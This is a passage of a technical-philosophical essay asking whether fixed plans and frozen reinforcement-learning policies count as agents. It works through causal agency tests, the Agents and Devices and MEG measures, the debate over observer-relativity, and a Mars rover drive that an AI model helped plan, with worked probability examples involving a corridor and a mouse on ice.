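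The answer may vary among acceptable frames. Kenton said in the comments that he expected the presence of agency to survive a coarser choice of variables, though the number of agents and the labels might not. He had no results to support this, and the paper is more cautious, saying that the level of detail may affect whether agents are discovered. The fixed-plan example partly supports his expectation. Dropping either the plan or the outcome from the model moves the labels but leaves an agent. Dropping both removes the agent, because the steps then have no effects in the model, and no terminal edge can enter the mechanism of a variable without effects.

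Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for relativity on a larger scale. They start from an account on which a system with agency has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. In their view, an observer has to make a prior commitment to decide whether a system meets any of these conditions:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a print job, the boundary could enclose the printer alone or the printer and the slicer.
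- **Source of action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of causal variables can decide whether there is an agent. Their paper is therefore not independent evidence on this point.
- **Goal.** Any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. They mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C, which one could describe as aiming at just that. A running plan could likewise have the "goal" of performing its steps in order, which it would achieve even while the printer filled the bed with loose plastic.
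- **Adaptation.** A rule that maps each situation to an action looks adaptive if any change in output counts. It looks fixed if one considers that the same input always produces the same action.

A fixed plan is harder to fit into the last of these, because no observation made during the run affects its steps. Whether the printer counts as adaptive depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the file is an input from outside, the printer could be called adaptive, since a different file produces different movements. If the file is part of the system and only later observations count as inputs, the output doesn't change in response to them, so the observer has no change to interpret.

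Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and give neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. They repeatedly call the choice "arbitrary", which seems too strong. An engineer who wants to know whether the printer will react if a part falls over should use a frame that begins after the file is final. Somebody who wants to know whether the movements serve a purpose has to include the planning, because any purpose could have affected the movements only then.

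The main risk is that someone will answer one of these questions and present the result as an answer to the other. For example, a company that wanted to describe its planning software as non-agentic could model only what happens after the software has produced a plan, and correctly report that the algorithm finds no agent. The report would be misleading unless the company also disclosed that its model starts after the planning is done.

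### A plan sent to Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The planner, one of Anthropic's Claude models, used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It then generated a path with *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions.

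Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They couldn't steer the rover during the drive because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

The waypoints were therefore fixed before the commands left Earth, but the exact track of the wheels was not. An animation of the second drive shows several possible paths in front of the rover, and JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the mission's drivers use the animation to understand why the rover chose one path over the others. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) describes AutoNav, the navigation system that makes such choices. AutoNav evaluates paths about six metres long while the rover is moving. It checks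 for places where a wheel could drop more than 35 centimetres or where the ground could come too close to the rover's underside, and it re-plans the route around obstacles on the way to a preset destination.

If a boulder had rolled onto the route after the commands were sent, the rover could have driven around it, but the list of waypoints would have stayed the same. If a waypoint had become a poor place to go, AutoNav, as JPL describes it, would still have treated it as the destination. The waypoints were a fixed plan, and the rover used closed-loop control to choose its path between them.

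The planning also involved people, not just the AI model. JPL says that the route was created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers made minor changes to it. Ground-level photographs, which the model did not have when it planned the route, showed the engineers more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow stretch, and the rover's drivers divided the path more finely there. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good, so its admission of these corrections is probably reliable.

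The engineers received the information about the ripples before the commands were sent, but the model never did, so the information affected the final plan but couldn't have affected the model's draft. A causal graph of the drive should therefore have separate variables for the draft, set by the AI model, and the final plan, set by the engineers. If the analysis starts when the commands leave Earth, neither variable is a decision any longer, and the only possible decision left is the rover's choice of track between waypoints.

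## What do tests based on observed behaviour say about a scripted run?

The causal test requires changing the conditions before the planner runs and seeing whether the plan changes too, which is often impossible. Someone who finds a log of a robot's movements has only that log and whatever they know about the surroundings. Some researchers have therefore proposed tests that work from this kind of record. Like Kenton and colleagues, they start from Dennett, but from a different part of his view, which is that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict what it does.

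Fixed plans are awkward for such tests, because a good plan looks purposeful for as long as the world stays as the planner expected.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two families of hypotheses about a system. An observer can describe the system as a *device*, using an input-output rule such as "turn right at a wall", or as an *agent*, using a goal and working out the moves from the best way of reaching it. Any physical system can be described both ways, so the question is which description predicts better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

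The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. The devices react to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. The agents head for one of the balloons by the shortest route but make mistakes at some unknown rate.

Each family assigns a probability to the whole run. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $A$ the number of possible moves, which is 4 here. For a goal $u$, let $T^+$ be the number of steps on which the triangle made the best move towards $u$. If there is only one best move at every step, the agent formulas reduce to

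$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{(A-1)^{T-T^+}} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}} \qquad\qquad M_g = \frac{1}{4}\sum_u \pi_u$$

The first factor comes from assuming that each mistake is equally likely to be any of the wrong moves. The second comes from averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1, and it equals $1/(T+1)$ for a run without mistakes. $M_g$ then averages over the four balloons.

For devices, let $T_c$ be the number of times the triangle was in situation $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ the number of those times on which it made move $i$. Then

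$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!}$$

The formula assigns a higher probability to consistent reactions. A situation that comes up once contributes a factor of 1/4 whatever the triangle does. One that comes up ten times and always gets the same response contributes 1/286, far more than the one in a million that ten random guesses would give.

If the observer starts out with no preference between the families, Bayes' rule gives

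$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{run}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of $d$ between the two families corresponds to odds of $e^d$ to 1, and the last column lists these odds.

| Run | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
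| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 110 billion to 1 for device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

(One line of the paper's results for the wall-follower implies a difference of 17.24 instead of 25.46. The device description wins by a wide margin either way.)

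These verdicts mostly match intuition. The slow run to the blue balloon is still attributed to an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by chance. In the last row, guessing each move at random would score $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, better than either family, so the 92% probability that the random mover is a device means only that the device family did less badly.

Orseau and colleagues mention that the experimenter can make the triangle follow a set sequence of actions, so any of these runs could be scripted. The formulas take only the moves and the surroundings as inputs. A scripted run to the magenta balloon therefore gets the same odds of 940 to 1 in favour of an agent as a run with the same moves in which something chose each move as the run unfolded.

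### A script in a corridor

Readers can follow the numbers by hand on a simpler route. Orseau and colleagues did not test this route, so the figures below are new calculations using their formulas. Suppose a corridor runs ten squares to the right, turns, and runs ten squares down to one of the four balloons. The triangle starts facing right, and a script moves it right ten times, then down ten times.

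Every move is the best one for reaching that balloon, so the agent family gives the run a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{21} = \frac{1}{84}$$

Under the device family, the run contains four situations, and the probability of the triangle's moves in each is given in brackets. The triangle faces an empty square on its right ten times and moves right each time (1/286). At the corner it faces a wall and moves down (1/4). It then faces an empty square below it eight times (1/165), and finally the balloon (1/4). Multiplying these gives the whole run a probability of 1/755,040, or about 1.3 in a million. The odds are about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the triangle being an agent.

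Now suppose a wall drops in front of the triangle just after it turns the corner and takes its first step down. A longer route to the balloon stays open, so the best move is to go back up. The script doesn't change, so the triangle presses against the wall for its last nine steps.

These nine steps are now mistakes for anything that wants the balloon. The agent family's probability falls to

$$\frac{1}{84} \times \frac{1}{\binom{20}{11}} \times \frac{1}{3^9} \approx \frac{1}{278 \text{ billion}}$$

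But "When there is a wall below, press down" is a perfectly regular reaction, and the device family gives the run a probability of $1/286 \times 1/4 \times 1/220 = 1/251{,}680$. The odds are therefore about 1.1 million to 1 for device. The agent family's figure counts only the balloon at the end of the corridor. Including the other three balloons could at most quadruple that figure, and the odds would still be more than 250,000 to 1 for device.

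The odds change to about 368,000 to 1 if the triangle still faced an empty square when it first pressed down and the wall dropped during that step. They shrink to about 87 to 1 if the wall closes off the only route, because every move is then equally useless and the formulas no longer count pressing against the wall as a mistake. The verdict is "device" in each case, even though the script contains the same twenty commands as before and came from the same source.

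Neither family contains the true explanation. Orseau and colleagues met a version of this problem in a run where the triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to another. When they considered only agents that keep one goal throughout, the device description scored better, with 64.49 against 92.14 for the agent description (lower is better). When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent score improved to 30.30, better than the device score.

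The corridor needs a different additional hypothesis, that a planner worked out the route on the old map and then followed it without checking for changes. All twenty moves are best moves on the old map, so this third hypothesis gives the run a probability of about 1/84 whether or not the wall drops. In the undisturbed run, it ties with the ordinary agent hypothesis, and the track alone cannot distinguish them. In the blocked run, it is favoured over the device family by about 3,000 to 1.

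The goal-directedness that the test detects is therefore a fit between the steps and the planner's map, and the wall doesn't change that fit. The blocked run shows that nothing was still steering towards the balloon when the wall dropped into place.

The corridor is too plain for the blocked run to be strong evidence of a planner over a plain recording, meaning a list of moves with no purpose behind it. The device family doesn't include recordings, because its members react only to the last move and the square ahead. If all twenty-step recordings are equally likely, the chance of this one is $1/4^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. But the run follows a simple pattern, some steps in one direction and then the rest in another, and only 228 twenty-step scripts fit that pattern. The run is less than 3 times as likely under the planner hypothesis as under a random pick from those 228. A route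 with four turns would be better evidence, since about 1.26 million scripts have that many turns, while the planner hypothesis still gives the route a probability of 1/84 as long as it is the only shortest one.

The idea of judging moves against the mover's own map has an experimental counterpart in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal, one step at a time. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps got roughly 70% of the squares right. They showed the approximate positions of the model and the goal but represented walls poorly.

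On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right on the reconstructed map. The figure ranged from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. An observer with only the moves and the true map would have counted all the wrong moves against the model.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. An inaccurate map will match some bad moves by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the true map somewhat better than the reconstructed one. Altering the internal activity in a single layer also did not change the moves, so it is unclear whether the model acts on the map the probe found.

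### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which does not use devices. Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed towards a given utility to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising that utility" predicts the decision better than pure chance does.

To make predictions, the hypothesis has to specify how a system with that goal behaves, including an incompetent one. MacDermott and colleagues take each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve and pick the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision this gives a family of policies with one dial, $\beta$:

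$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the choice and $s$ is what the system has observed. At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably, and a negative $\beta$ makes it favour the worst. The score of an actual policy $\pi$ is the predictive success of the best-fitting member of the family, minus that of a random guess:

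$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right]$$

where $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. With several decisions the terms add up.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and then moves. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time. That policy gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of $-0.50$, against $-0.69$ for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 ($\log 2$), the maximum for one choice between two options.

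The mouse on the ice sees nothing before it chooses, so going right is the better choice when the cheese is usually on the right. In that case, a policy with a very large $\beta$ predicts "right" with near certainty. The clockwork mouse always rolls right, so it scores 0.69.

If the cheese's probabilities are then reversed so that going left is better, the clockwork mouse still rolls right and still scores 0.69, because a policy with a very large negative $\beta$ predicts "right" just as well. A mouse that noticed the change and switched to the left would also score 0.69. When the probabilities are held constant during each measurement, MEG therefore doesn't distinguish the clockwork mouse from the mouse that adapted.

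MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, MEG, treats the worst possible policy like the best, and they defend this. MEG is meant to show how unlikely a performance is to be accidental, and reliably missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliably finding it. They also offer a signed version, which is negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. With this version, the clockwork mouse's score would go from $+0.69$ to $-0.69$ when the cheese moves. The change in sign reflects the failure, but it would be odd to conclude that a toy with no sensors had switched from pursuing cheese to avoiding it.

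When there are only two moves to choose from at each step, the formula for agents in *Agents and Devices* also gives twenty wrong moves out of twenty the same probability as twenty right ones, because it averages over every error rate up to 100%. With four moves to choose from, the two probabilities differ because there are three ways to go wrong at each step.

MEG works better when the situation varies across the runs being measured. If the cheese is on the left in half the runs and the mouse can see it, a mouse that always goes right heads towards the cheese only half the time. No value of $\beta$ predicts the mouse's moves better than a coin toss, so the score is 0.

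For a planned run, the result depends on whether the variation happens before or after planning. Suppose the planner sees where the cheese is before each job and writes "go left" or "go right" to match. Over many jobs, the plan always points towards the cheese the planner saw, and scores 0.69. If somebody puts the cheese on a random side after the planner has finished, the steps are unrelated to its final position and score 0 with respect to it. The score of 0.69 measures the planning and the score of 0 measures the execution, the same split as in the corridor calculation.

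MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their measure is this dependence on circumstances. A utility that predicts behaviour well in one range of situations may fail in another. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do for their own test, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit. For the mouse on the ice, the result would depend on how this was done. Scoring each setting separately would still give the clockwork mouse the maximum score in both, but pooling the two settings, and treating the setting as part of what the mouse could respond to, would lower its score to 0.

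The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer allows arbitrary utilities over a system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goal-directedness towards something other than the actions, such as where the system ends up.

### Accidental success and single choices

Kenton and colleagues read the approach of Orseau and colleagues as a compression test, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of a goal. They object that the description of a single choice between two options is already as short as it can be, so a goal can't shorten it. They also object that the test can count a system as an agent when it succeeds only by accident, as with the rock in the pipe.

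The formulas support the first objection. For one choice between left and right, both families give a probability of 1/2, so the observer is as undecided as before. If a mouse rolls right twenty times in the same situation, both families give 1/21, and the two formulas stay equal however many more times it rolls right.

Here too, variation helps tell an agent from a device. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese on the left in ten runs and on the right in ten, cheese is the only goal under consideration, and the devices react only to the side they see. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the record has probability 1/21 under the agent family and 1/121 under the device family, which is about 6 to 1 for agent. If it always goes right, the odds are about 32,000 to 1 for device. Kenton and colleagues are right about the single choice, but the weakness comes from how little the record contains.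 Their own test overcomes this by adding experiments, which make the record richer.

The clockwork mouse gets the maximum MEG score for its single choice, but that maximum is only 0.69. This score means that the goal hypothesis predicts the choice twice as well as chance, and odds of 2 to 1 are weak evidence. A script of twenty steps, with four possible moves at each step and no equally good alternative route, can score up to $20 \log 4 \approx 27.7$, which corresponds to odds of about a trillion to one against random moves.

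The same reasoning limits the objection about accidents. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff and widened the goal from one square to four. The score for the grid's actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When many policies would succeed, success is weak evidence of purpose. Many rocks might have blocked a pipe, so a measure of this kind should give a low score to the one that did.

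A long plan that succeeds is hard to see as an accident. The triangle reached its balloon because a person or program had worked out the route. A positive test result for agency therefore correctly indicates that a goal shaped the moves. But an observer would be wrong to attribute that goal to the triangle and expect it to walk around a wall.

### Is agency in the eye of the observer?

Orseau and colleagues accept that whether to call something an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of description. In an extreme case, the observer's device family contains every possible computer program, weighted only by length. One of those programs is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's fixed length to the description, however long the run. This limits the advantage of the agent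 description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also weighting programs by running time, which largely removes the limit.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives the most developed account of the observer's role. It treats agency as a perspective the observer may choose to take, and leaves open whether some systems are also "true" agents. The observer describes a system using an imagined environment that includes a criterion for success. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" and needn't resemble the real one.

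Every system provably has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Such a description can uniquely identify a system if and only if the system is deterministic. A script that an executor follows exactly is deterministic, so some set of goals and beliefs fits it and no other system. For the blocked triangle, that set might include the beliefs that the corridor is open and that bumping into something is no reason to think otherwise.

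Everything has such a description, so having one is no evidence that a plan in progress is an agent. McGregor and colleagues also give their observer far more than a log. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so it would know from the start that the script responds to none. McGregor and colleagues and the causal camp both use counterfactuals about behaviour, so their dispute is narrower than it looks. The causal test varies the effects of actions, in cases where the system can take account of the change, while McGregor and colleagues vary the inputs.

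Observer-relativity is a fair reply to the objection that a test gives different people different answers, but a weaker reply to the objection about accidents. Someone who has seen only the undisturbed corridor run and calls the triangle an agent will predict that it turns back when a wall drops, and that prediction is false no matter who makes it. If agency is whatever helps prediction, calling the triangle an agent was less useful than it seemed, because the description fails at the first obstacle.

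In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude, more sceptically, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments concern MEG. They point out, for example, that every policy has a MEG of 0 in a grid without cheese, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese there as any other. MacDermott and colleagues count this in favour of the measure, since a system can't be directed at something it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed.

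The fixed plan makes their example somewhat more convincing. If someone eats the cheese after the planner has written the route, the toy mouse still rolls towards an empty square and scores 0 for goal-directedness towards cheese, although cheese is the only reason it went that way. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this, writing that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

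Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely an observer should specify a goal. A mouse might want cheese, or this particular piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. A script makes the problem worse. The track through the corridor fits both a planner whose goal was the balloon and one whose goal was the square where the balloon was. An observer could tell the two apart only by moving the balloon before the next planning session.

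Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This seems right for a single record, as the corridor odds shifted by a factor of billions depending on the observer's map and hypotheses. But as with the causal labels, observers with different frameworks can still agree on what each experiment would show. Rajcic and Søgaard propose running systems in realistic simulations and watching how their behaviour unfolds under varying constraints, which is close to the experiments that the causal definition requires.

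Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) raise a different objection in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They argue that predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent is distinct from finding the causal mechanism behind that behaviour, and that a theory of agency should supply the mechanism. In particular, it should explain how an act starts inside a system rather than merely happening to it. They direct this objection at a line of work that models agents from outside, including that of Kenton and colleagues.

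The corridor example supports Ohmura and colleagues' criticism of purely observational tests. In the undisturbed run, a live agent and a blind executor of an old plan would make the same twenty moves, even though the agent decides on every step and the executor makes no decisions after the first. The criticism fits the causal definition less well, because its experiments distinguish the two systems and show which parts of the process respond to what, even if they don't explain what happens inside the planner. Ohmura and colleagues want that explanation because they are interested in responsibility, and their most demanding level of agency requires a system to determine its own actions. A script whose steps were all settled before it started would presumably fall well short of that level.

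## Is a frozen policy in the same position as a frozen plan?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, and a training process adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers often stop the training before they put the system to use, which freezes the weights. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy of this kind is in general not an agent, because if its actions began to have different effects, only retraining would produce a different policy. But they count the policy together with its training process as an agent, for the same reason that they count a thermostat together with its designers as one.

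The planner that produces a fixed plan seems to play the same role as the training process that produces a frozen policy. This parallel is good for some frozen policies and poor for others, because a policy, unlike a fixed plan, can use what it observes.

### Three policies with frozen weights

Three cases test the verdict. In the first, a mouse-like program trains in a row of three squares where the cheese is always on the left, and learns to go left. If somebody then moves the cheese to the right, the program still goes left. Hardly anyone would object to calling it a non-agent.

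In the second case, the program can observe the squares. The cheese was always on the left during training, but the program learned to head for the cheese wherever it is, so it goes right when the cheese is moved to the right. Its weights are just as frozen as in the first case, but calling it "not an agent" sounds less natural.

The third case is a language model that controls a character in a simulated world. Somebody weakens the gravity in that world. The model notices that things fall more slowly, reasons about this in the text it produces, and starts to move its character differently. Its weights have not changed, but it meets the causal definition of an agent because it changed how it acts when its actions began to have different effects.

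Whether a system with a frozen policy counts as an agent depends on how the modeller separates the policy from the mechanism that sets it, and it isn't always clear which choice is right. If the modeller considers the frozen policy on its own, the mechanism is trivial, since it supplies the same trained policy whatever the world is like. If the modeller includes training, the mechanism is the training process. For the language model, the modeller could equally treat the reasoning as the mechanism and the way of moving that results from it as the policy.

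### Four mice on the same ice

It helps to separate two abilities that the word "adapts" runs together. Take the mouse on the ice again, which ends up on the side it heads for with probability $p = 0.75$, with the cheese on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. Four systems can control it:

- **Fixed plan:** "go right", written in advance.
- **Fixed rule:** "go where you see the cheese", with no way of changing the rule.
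- **Blind replanner:** somebody tells it the current $p$ and $q$ and it picks the better direction, but it can't see the cheese.
- **Sighted replanner:** somebody tells it the current $p$, and it also sees the cheese.

The changes happen after the plan and the rule are final but before the mouse moves, and the replanners get this information in time to choose again. The chances below of getting the cheese are new calculations using the numbers from Kenton and colleagues' example.

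| System | No change | Cheese reversed ($q = 0.1$) | Slipping reversed ($p = 0.25$) | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fixed rule | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blind replanner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sighted replanner | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The fixed rule succeeds whenever the mouse ends up on the side it heads for, so its chance of success is $p$. It adapts fully when the cheese moves. But when the slipping reverses, the mouse keeps heading for the cheese and slides away from it three times out of four. The rule responds to observations, but the policy stays the same. The blind replanner observes nothing during the run, but it picks a new policy whenever somebody tells it that the old one has stopped working.

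The last column shows that good results don't prove that a system adapted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how effectively a system adapts by comparing its performance with and without an intervention. By that measure, the fixed plan handles a double reversal perfectly, because the two changes cancel out. One has to test each change separately to see that the plan did not adapt.

Moving the cheese also doesn't distinguish the fixed rule from the sighted replanner, which both score 0.75. The best rule is the same wherever the cheese usually is, as it was for the mouse that could smell the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use a general criterion for this from game theory, called *s-reachability*. Roughly, a mechanism is relevant to a decision if the decision-maker could still learn something about its utility from knowing about the mechanism, given what it already observes and what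 it chooses. The ice meets this criterion here and the cheese's usual location doesn't, so an experimenter has to change the ice.

This weakens the second of the three cases. A frozen rule and a real chooser would both follow visible cheese to a new side, so this adaptive-looking behaviour doesn't tell them apart. The case is no stronger if the graph leaves out the cheese's position and records only how often the program goes each way. That frequency changes when the cheese moves, which gives an arrow between mechanisms, but the arrow is terminal only if the response stops when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the ice sends the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses, the frozen rule still follows the cheese, just as the soft rock still wears down when its size makes no difference to the water. The algorithm therefore finds no decision.

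### Which process chooses the policy?

The language model is harder to dismiss, because it seems to behave like the sighted replanner. A much simpler frozen rule shows how this is possible. Let the mouse make one practice slide and then return to the middle. If the slide took it to the side it chose, it heads towards the cheese it sees. Otherwise it heads away. On normal ice, the practice slide gives the right advice with probability 0.75, so the chance of cheese is

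$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

The calculation and its result are the same on reversed ice. With nine practice slides and a majority vote, the chance rises to about 0.73 on either kind of ice, close to the sighted replanner's 0.75. The whole rule is fixed in advance, and nobody tells the mouse anything about the ice.

The practising mouse changes its policy if "policy" means whatever governs the last move, because the results of its practice slides determine whether that is "towards the cheese" or "away from the cheese", and those results depend on the ice. It is also accurate to say that the mouse keeps the same policy, if "policy" means the whole rule, including the practice.

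A little notation shows why no such redescription is available for a fixed plan. Suppose a policy $\pi$ has been running for a while and has observed a history $h$. What remains is a rule for the rest of the run, which we can write $\pi_h$. For the practising mouse, $\pi_h$ depends on $h$, so a modeller can treat the practice as a process that picks a policy. For a fixed plan of $n$ steps, after $t$ steps,

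$$\pi_h = (p_{t+1}, p_{t+2}, \dots, p_n) \quad \text{for every } h$$

where $p_{t+1}$ is the next entry in the plan. Wherever the modeller cuts the run in two, the first part has no influence on what the second part does. A plan could include nine practice slides, but the mouse would then go right however they turned out, and would get the cheese with probability 0.70 or 0.30, as before. The only process that could have chosen differently is the planner, and it has already finished.

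So a frozen policy is in the same position as a frozen plan only if nothing inside the policy chooses anything. Describing a system's behaviour as a choice between policies isn't enough to show that something inside it chooses. We could say that seeing the cheese on the left "chooses" the policy "go left", but we could also say that a cold room "chooses" the thermostat's policy of heating. The test is whether the system's behaviour adapts when the effects of its actions change, and to which changes it adapts. The program that heads for visible cheese adapts to none, since it fails on reversed ice. The practising mouse adapts to the ice, but it would go on seeking the cheese if the cheese became poisonous. MacDermott and colleagues call the range of environmental changes that a system handles its *robustness*, and the range of changes in utility its *retargetability*. The practising mouse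 has a little robustness and no retargetability.

Fixed weights therefore don't show whether the language model is an agent. The relevant evidence is how it behaves when gravity changes, when a tool it relies on starts to do something else, or when its instructions change. This is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' wording, since they say only that *most* systems trained by reinforcement learning would need retraining to pursue a different policy. That was a fair description of the small policies they had in mind, but it is a poor guide to a model that can reason about a change while it runs.

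### A new plan after every run

A fixed plan can't adapt while it runs, but planners often write more than one plan. Kenton and colleagues' derivation of mechanism variables from repeated choices applies to such planners. Their example is a two-round *bandit* problem in which the reward in round 1 shapes the program's rule in round 2. Merging the rounds turns that influence into a direct arrow from payout to rule. Observing the merged rule means observing the rule in round 2, while intervening on it means setting the rule in both rounds. The arrow is terminal because the second reward has no further effects, so Algorithm 2 identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

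Nothing in the derivation requires the choice to be a single move. It can be a whole plan. Suppose nobody tells the toy mouse's planner the values of $p$ and $q$, but it does learn after each run whether the toy found the cheese. After a success it prints the same direction again, and after a failure it prints the other one. Under the usual conditions, it prints "go right" next if the toy went right and succeeded or went left and failed. Either way, the chance is 0.7. The toy therefore finds the cheese with probability

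$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Suppose someone permanently reverses the probabilities of where the cheese is, just after the planner has printed a plan. In the next run, the chance of getting cheese drops to $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, because the plan still reflects the old probabilities. After that run, the planner prints "go right" with probability only 0.3, and the chance of getting cheese returns to 0.58.

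The toy never responds to anything during a run. Across runs, it fits the formula for closed-loop control, $a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, if each action $a_t$ is an entire plan and each observation is the result of an earlier run. The drop to 0.42 also shows that the merging step in the derivation assumes a change in payouts applies to both rounds. Changing only round 2 doesn't alter the second plan, so an experimenter looking for the arrow has to change the payouts in both rounds.

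### How long does a change have to last?

As long as nothing changes, the planner that learns by switching after failures gets the cheese 58% of the time, while one that always printed "go right" would get it 70% of the time. Keeping a longer record would bring the learning planner closer to 70%, but it would then take longer to detect a change.

Whether the learner does better than the permanent plan "go right" depends on how often the world changes. Suppose the cheese switches between its usual arrangement and the reverse at regular intervals. The plan averages 0.50, since it faces favourable and unfavourable conditions equally often. If the cheese switches before every run, the learner is always one run out of date and scores 0.42, which is worse than the plan. If the cheese switches every two runs, the learner averages $(0.42 + 0.58)/2 = 0.50$, the same as the plan. With a switch every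 three runs, the learner averages about 0.53, and its average approaches 0.58 as the intervals grow.

Calling a system adaptive is therefore incomplete without giving a timescale. The learner adapts to changes that last many runs but is harmed by changes that last only one. If a run takes ten minutes, the learner can cope with a new arrangement that lasts all afternoon but not with one that lasts fifteen minutes.

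MacDermott and colleagues connect timescales with Dennett's four kinds of agent. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. The planner that switches after failures is Skinnerian, and the one that calculates the best direction from $p$ and $q$ is Popperian, because it can discard a bad direction before the toy tries it. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian, since they can learn from prompts and learn a great deal from human writing during training. Any of these processes might produce the same single run to the right. They differ in how soon, and through what kind of information, the next run could change.

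On a more demanding view, agents are systems that plan to plan again, with more information or other resources than they had before. For example, someone reading a phone while walking looks up near a door because they can't plan how to open it until they know where the handle is. A fixed plan can be part of this repeated planning. The two test prints that Lin and colleagues photograph follow fixed instructions, and their purpose is to give the optimiser the information it needs to write better instructions for later prints.

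This view would exclude a planner that writes one good plan and is then deleted. Kenton and colleagues' definition could still count that planner as an agent, as long as it would have written a different plan if it had been told of a relevant change. The demanding view seems too narrow as a definition, since a person who makes one well-informed decision and dies the next minute has surely acted. But it does identify a limitation of the one-off planner, which can allow for changes it is told about or foresees but has no way of finding out that it was wrong.

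### A map from worlds to policies

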